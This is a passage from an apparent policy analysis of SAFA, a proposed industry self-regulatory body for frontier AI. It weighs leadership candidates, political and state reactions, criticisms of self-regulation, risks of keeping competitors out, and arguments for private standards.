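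This explanation also accounts for Friedberg, whom the political readings explain poorly because he has never held public office and there are more famous investors. But it does not explain why the companies would approach Krishnan in particular. A member can quickly add a name to a list, but an approach on behalf of three rivals requires some agreement among them.

The list probably reflects whom the group knew, and the leak probably distorted it somewhat. If the group did approach Krishnan, it probably did so because it wanted goodwill in Washington and because he would be useful in dealing with Meta. A deliberate bipartisan plan is the weakest of the three political readings.

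### What each candidate would mean to others

The public reactions below concern SAFA, self-regulation or AI policy in general, not the candidates. Everything in this table, including how a group would receive a candidate, is inferred from that candidate's record.

| Audience | Krishnan | Prabhakar | Rice | Friedberg | Barnes or Christiano as adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | A former colleague | A public critic | A Republican who once opposed Trump | A friend of David Sacks | Possible "doomers", especially Christiano |
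| Republicans wary of technology companies | An industry insider who favors more immigration | A Biden official | A familiar conservative from the old establishment | Another Silicon Valley investor | Former OpenAI staff |
| Democrats | An opponent of state AI laws | One of their own | Acceptable to some, despite Iraq | Too close to Trump's allies | Experts with few party ties |
| States with AI laws | Someone who tried to stop them | A defender of their right to act | No clear position | No clear position | A source of better tests |
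| Meta | The most reassuring choice | Someone who won its signature in 2023 | A fair hearing, perhaps | Probably a light touch | A sign of harder tests |
| Nvidia and open-model developers | A supporter of open models | A risk of more rules | A risk of more security controls | Probably sympathetic | A risk of strict limits on release |
| Safety researchers | Dismissive of their main concern | Serious, with broader priorities | An outsider to the field | An outsider to the field | Colleagues |
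| Foreign governments | A voice for American dominance | A familiar official | An experienced diplomat | Largely unknown | Known to government testers |

Trump has dismissed calls for new AI laws as a "hoax", Geo News reports, and White House officials want the United States to stay ahead of China. They would probably welcome SAFA as an alternative to legislation as long as it did not delay releases much. Krishnan could reassure them about that, but doing so might limit what he could do the first time a model failed.

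Conservatives who distrust large companies object to self-regulatory organizations themselves, and no candidate's party membership would answer that objection. In September 2025 the Washington Examiner published an attack calling such organizations an "administrative state inside the administrative state". A year later the newspaper ran *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), in which Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy supported one for AI, but only if a federal supervisor could reject its rules. SAFA has no such supervisor, so it does not meet the main condition of even this sympathetic conservative.

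Some Democrats are working with Republicans on AI legislation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a draft federal AI bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. SAFA's leader would have to convince people like Trahan that a private body was a step toward such a law rather than a way to avoid one. Prabhakar could make that argument with some credibility, since she treated the 2023 promises in much the same way.

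The November 3 midterm elections affect SAFA mainly through congressional committees. From January 3, 2027, the majority party in each chamber chairs its committees and decides whom to summon. Krishnan could expect hostile questions from a Democratic majority about his work against state laws. Prabhakar could expect a friendlier hearing from Democrats, but would have to defend her record to a Republican majority. The elections also ended the campaign, which 李 gives as one reason for Congress's slow progress on AI. They did not change who runs the White House, the FTC or the Commerce Department, and Trump can veto AI bills until he leaves office.

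State governments have a more immediate interest. California's SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology describes OpenAI's proposal for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write such state laws into a federal one and then override the states. State officials could reasonably suspect that SAFA is meant to help override their laws. They would be more suspicious if its leader had helped write Trump's order against those laws.

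Meta and Nvidia should be treated separately, although both chief executives reportedly opposed the administration's regulator. Meta develops models that SAFA might one day test, though probably not in its first round. Nvidia sells chips to almost every developer, so it benefits from having more of them, and it has organized an alliance around open models. The alliance's 37 founding members include Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face, but not Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, according to The Next Web. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues for open models on the grounds that attackers already have frontier AI and defenders need it too. He wrote that in the Hugging Face attack "closed AI blocked essential forensics", while an open model reviewed more than 17,000 actions and helped contain the intruders. If SAFA's leader wanted open-model developers to take part, this alliance would be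 a sensible place to start, and Microsoft, which works with all three SAFA founders in the Frontier Model Forum, could make the introductions.

Many safety researchers want AI development to slow down, which a friend of the White House would find hard to deliver. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and the heads of five leading developers have called for slower progress. Hassabis's original plan allowed for a standards body to coordinate a slowdown, but Trump has threatened companies that try one. A chief executive whose value lay in good relations with Trump would have to risk those relations by making the request he most dislikes.

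Foreign governments are already asking for more than SAFA would provide. On September 22, two days before the names became public, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, Stan reports. Since August, the EU's executive, the European Commission, has been able to order evaluations and fine a model's developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Bill Gates warns AI could cause a billion deaths*. The Australian government proposed a safety regulator after an AI agent got into a Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Rice could help SAFA gain access to officials in Brussels and Canberra, but they would still ask what a voluntary American body adds to their own laws. SAFA's best answer would be test results they could not easily produce themselves.

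### The case that no leader would be enough

Some critics think it hardly matters who leads SAFA. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, told NBC, "No one thinks self-regulation is enough." He wants politicians and law enforcement to help design compulsory safeguards. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister and Meta executive, said at a conference in Amsterdam that AI laboratories can't keep marking their own homework (Constantin, 2026).

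Gates and Clegg were discussing the industry in general, but Austin, writing for Tech Policy Press, applies the criticism directly to SAFA. She argues that FINRA works only because the SEC oversees it, and that SAFA has no equivalent overseer and is unlikely to get one from a gridlocked Congress and an administration that favors speed. Austin thinks legitimate governance must be representative, transparent and accountable. In one poll she cites, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down.

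SAFA could meet part of that demand without a law by reserving board seats for people outside the industry and publishing its reasoning. Accountability is harder, because it requires someone outside SAFA and its funders who can overrule or remove the leader. An honest chief executive might make excellent decisions, but the public would have no remedy if the next one did not. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) reports a related complaint, that the laboratories are quietly shaping who gets to police them. SAFA's search fits that description even if it finds a good leader, because three developers are running it and the leader will judge their models.

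OpenAI, one of the founders, has conceded much of this. In its blueprint for a federal framework, it argued that decisions about frontier AI should go through "democratic processes" and that the federal government has abilities no private company can replicate, such as access to classified intelligence. ARI goes further, insisting that standards must be mandatory, enforceable and ultimately set by government. If OpenAI means what it wrote, SAFA should be a stopgap or a supplement to a law. The founders could make this clear by setting a date in the charter when SAFA must either come under public supervision or justify continuing without it. Hoefer proposes something similar for a compulsory body, whose powers would expire after five years unless Congress voted to renew them.

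### Keeping competitors out

A body founded by three rivals could also harm other companies without anyone intending it. Suppose a full assessment of a model costs $2 million. Google would hardly notice, but a start-up that had raised $20 million would spend a tenth of that before its first sale. If banks or government agencies bought only approved models, the start-up could not skip the assessment without losing them as customers.

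Open-model developers could also face standards they cannot meet. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off a customer and fix a fault overnight. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and the developer can neither see how it is used nor withdraw it. A standard that required constant monitoring would therefore be routine for Anthropic but impossible for an open-model developer. Models that nobody can withdraw do raise sound safety concerns, so it is difficult to tell whether such a rule is motivated by safety or self-interest.

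The government's record shows why smaller developers are nervous. In August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, but reportedly showed it only to selected companies. More than 25 organizations from across the political spectrum asked the White House to publish the text.

History supports the worry too. Most brokers joined FINRA's predecessor long before 1983, when Congress first generally required them to join a self-regulatory organization, largely because its members could give one another discounts that they had to refuse to outsiders. Hoefer cites the late requirement as evidence that AI can also start with a voluntary body, but membership was attractive because staying out was costly. SAFA will be tempted to recruit members the same way, and the inducements most likely to bring in Meta would also hurt a small developer that could not afford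 to join.

A narrow definition of frontier models would exempt most small companies, provided that the founders did not control it. Hoefer argues in the Washington Examiner that members should have no say over the threshold. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, would have CAISI set it. SAFA could voluntarily adopt a CAISI threshold if CAISI published one, and could charge for assessments based on a company's revenue. Developers of open models would welcome Krishnan's enthusiasm for such models, but a CAISI threshold and revenue-based fees would protect these developers better than a sympathetic chief executive, who might leave.

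### The defense of private standards

Supporters of private standards mainly argue that they are faster than legislation. A private body does not have to wait for a legislature, so SAFA could revise a test the same week a new model made it obsolete. In a law review article, Mueller (2026) finds standards better than traditional regulation in governance structure, use of technical expertise, adaptability and reach across borders. Mueller accepts that standards are not binding and that industry can capture them, but thinks careful design and government support can manage both problems.

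Clegg's other opinion, that the EU's AI Act was a "dog's dinner" built before ChatGPT, supports this side. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, but its main duties for the most capable general-purpose models did not take effect until August 2025. The power to fine their developers followed a year later. Constantin found no reports of its use in the first seven weeks, though a fine that soon would have been very quick for a regulator.

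Frazier, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks speed and accountability conflict. If a private body can keep a company out of the market, the Constitution requires close government supervision, which brings back the approvals and delays that the private body was supposed to avoid. This happened in securities regulation, where the SEC at first left most of the work to the exchanges, but after failures Congress greatly expanded the SEC's control in 1975. Frazier would split the job among several private evaluators, each supervised by an agency that knows the subject, and let only the government block a release. For now, SAFA avoids the constitutional problem he describes only because it has no power to block anything.

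Speed is also a weaker argument for SAFA in the United States than the European example suggests. California enacted SB 53 in 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed its more demanding predecessor, and two other large states soon followed. SAFA had not opened by early December 2026. Its advantage would come later, in setting details that legislators write badly and rarely update, such as which tests an auditor should run for deception.

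That suggests a use for SAFA that some of its critics could accept. State officials could compare a developer's safety practices with SAFA's standards when they check its claims under laws like SB 53. A SAFA chief executive who lost an argument with a founding company could then send the evidence to those officials, unless Congress had overridden the state laws by then, as OpenAI proposes.
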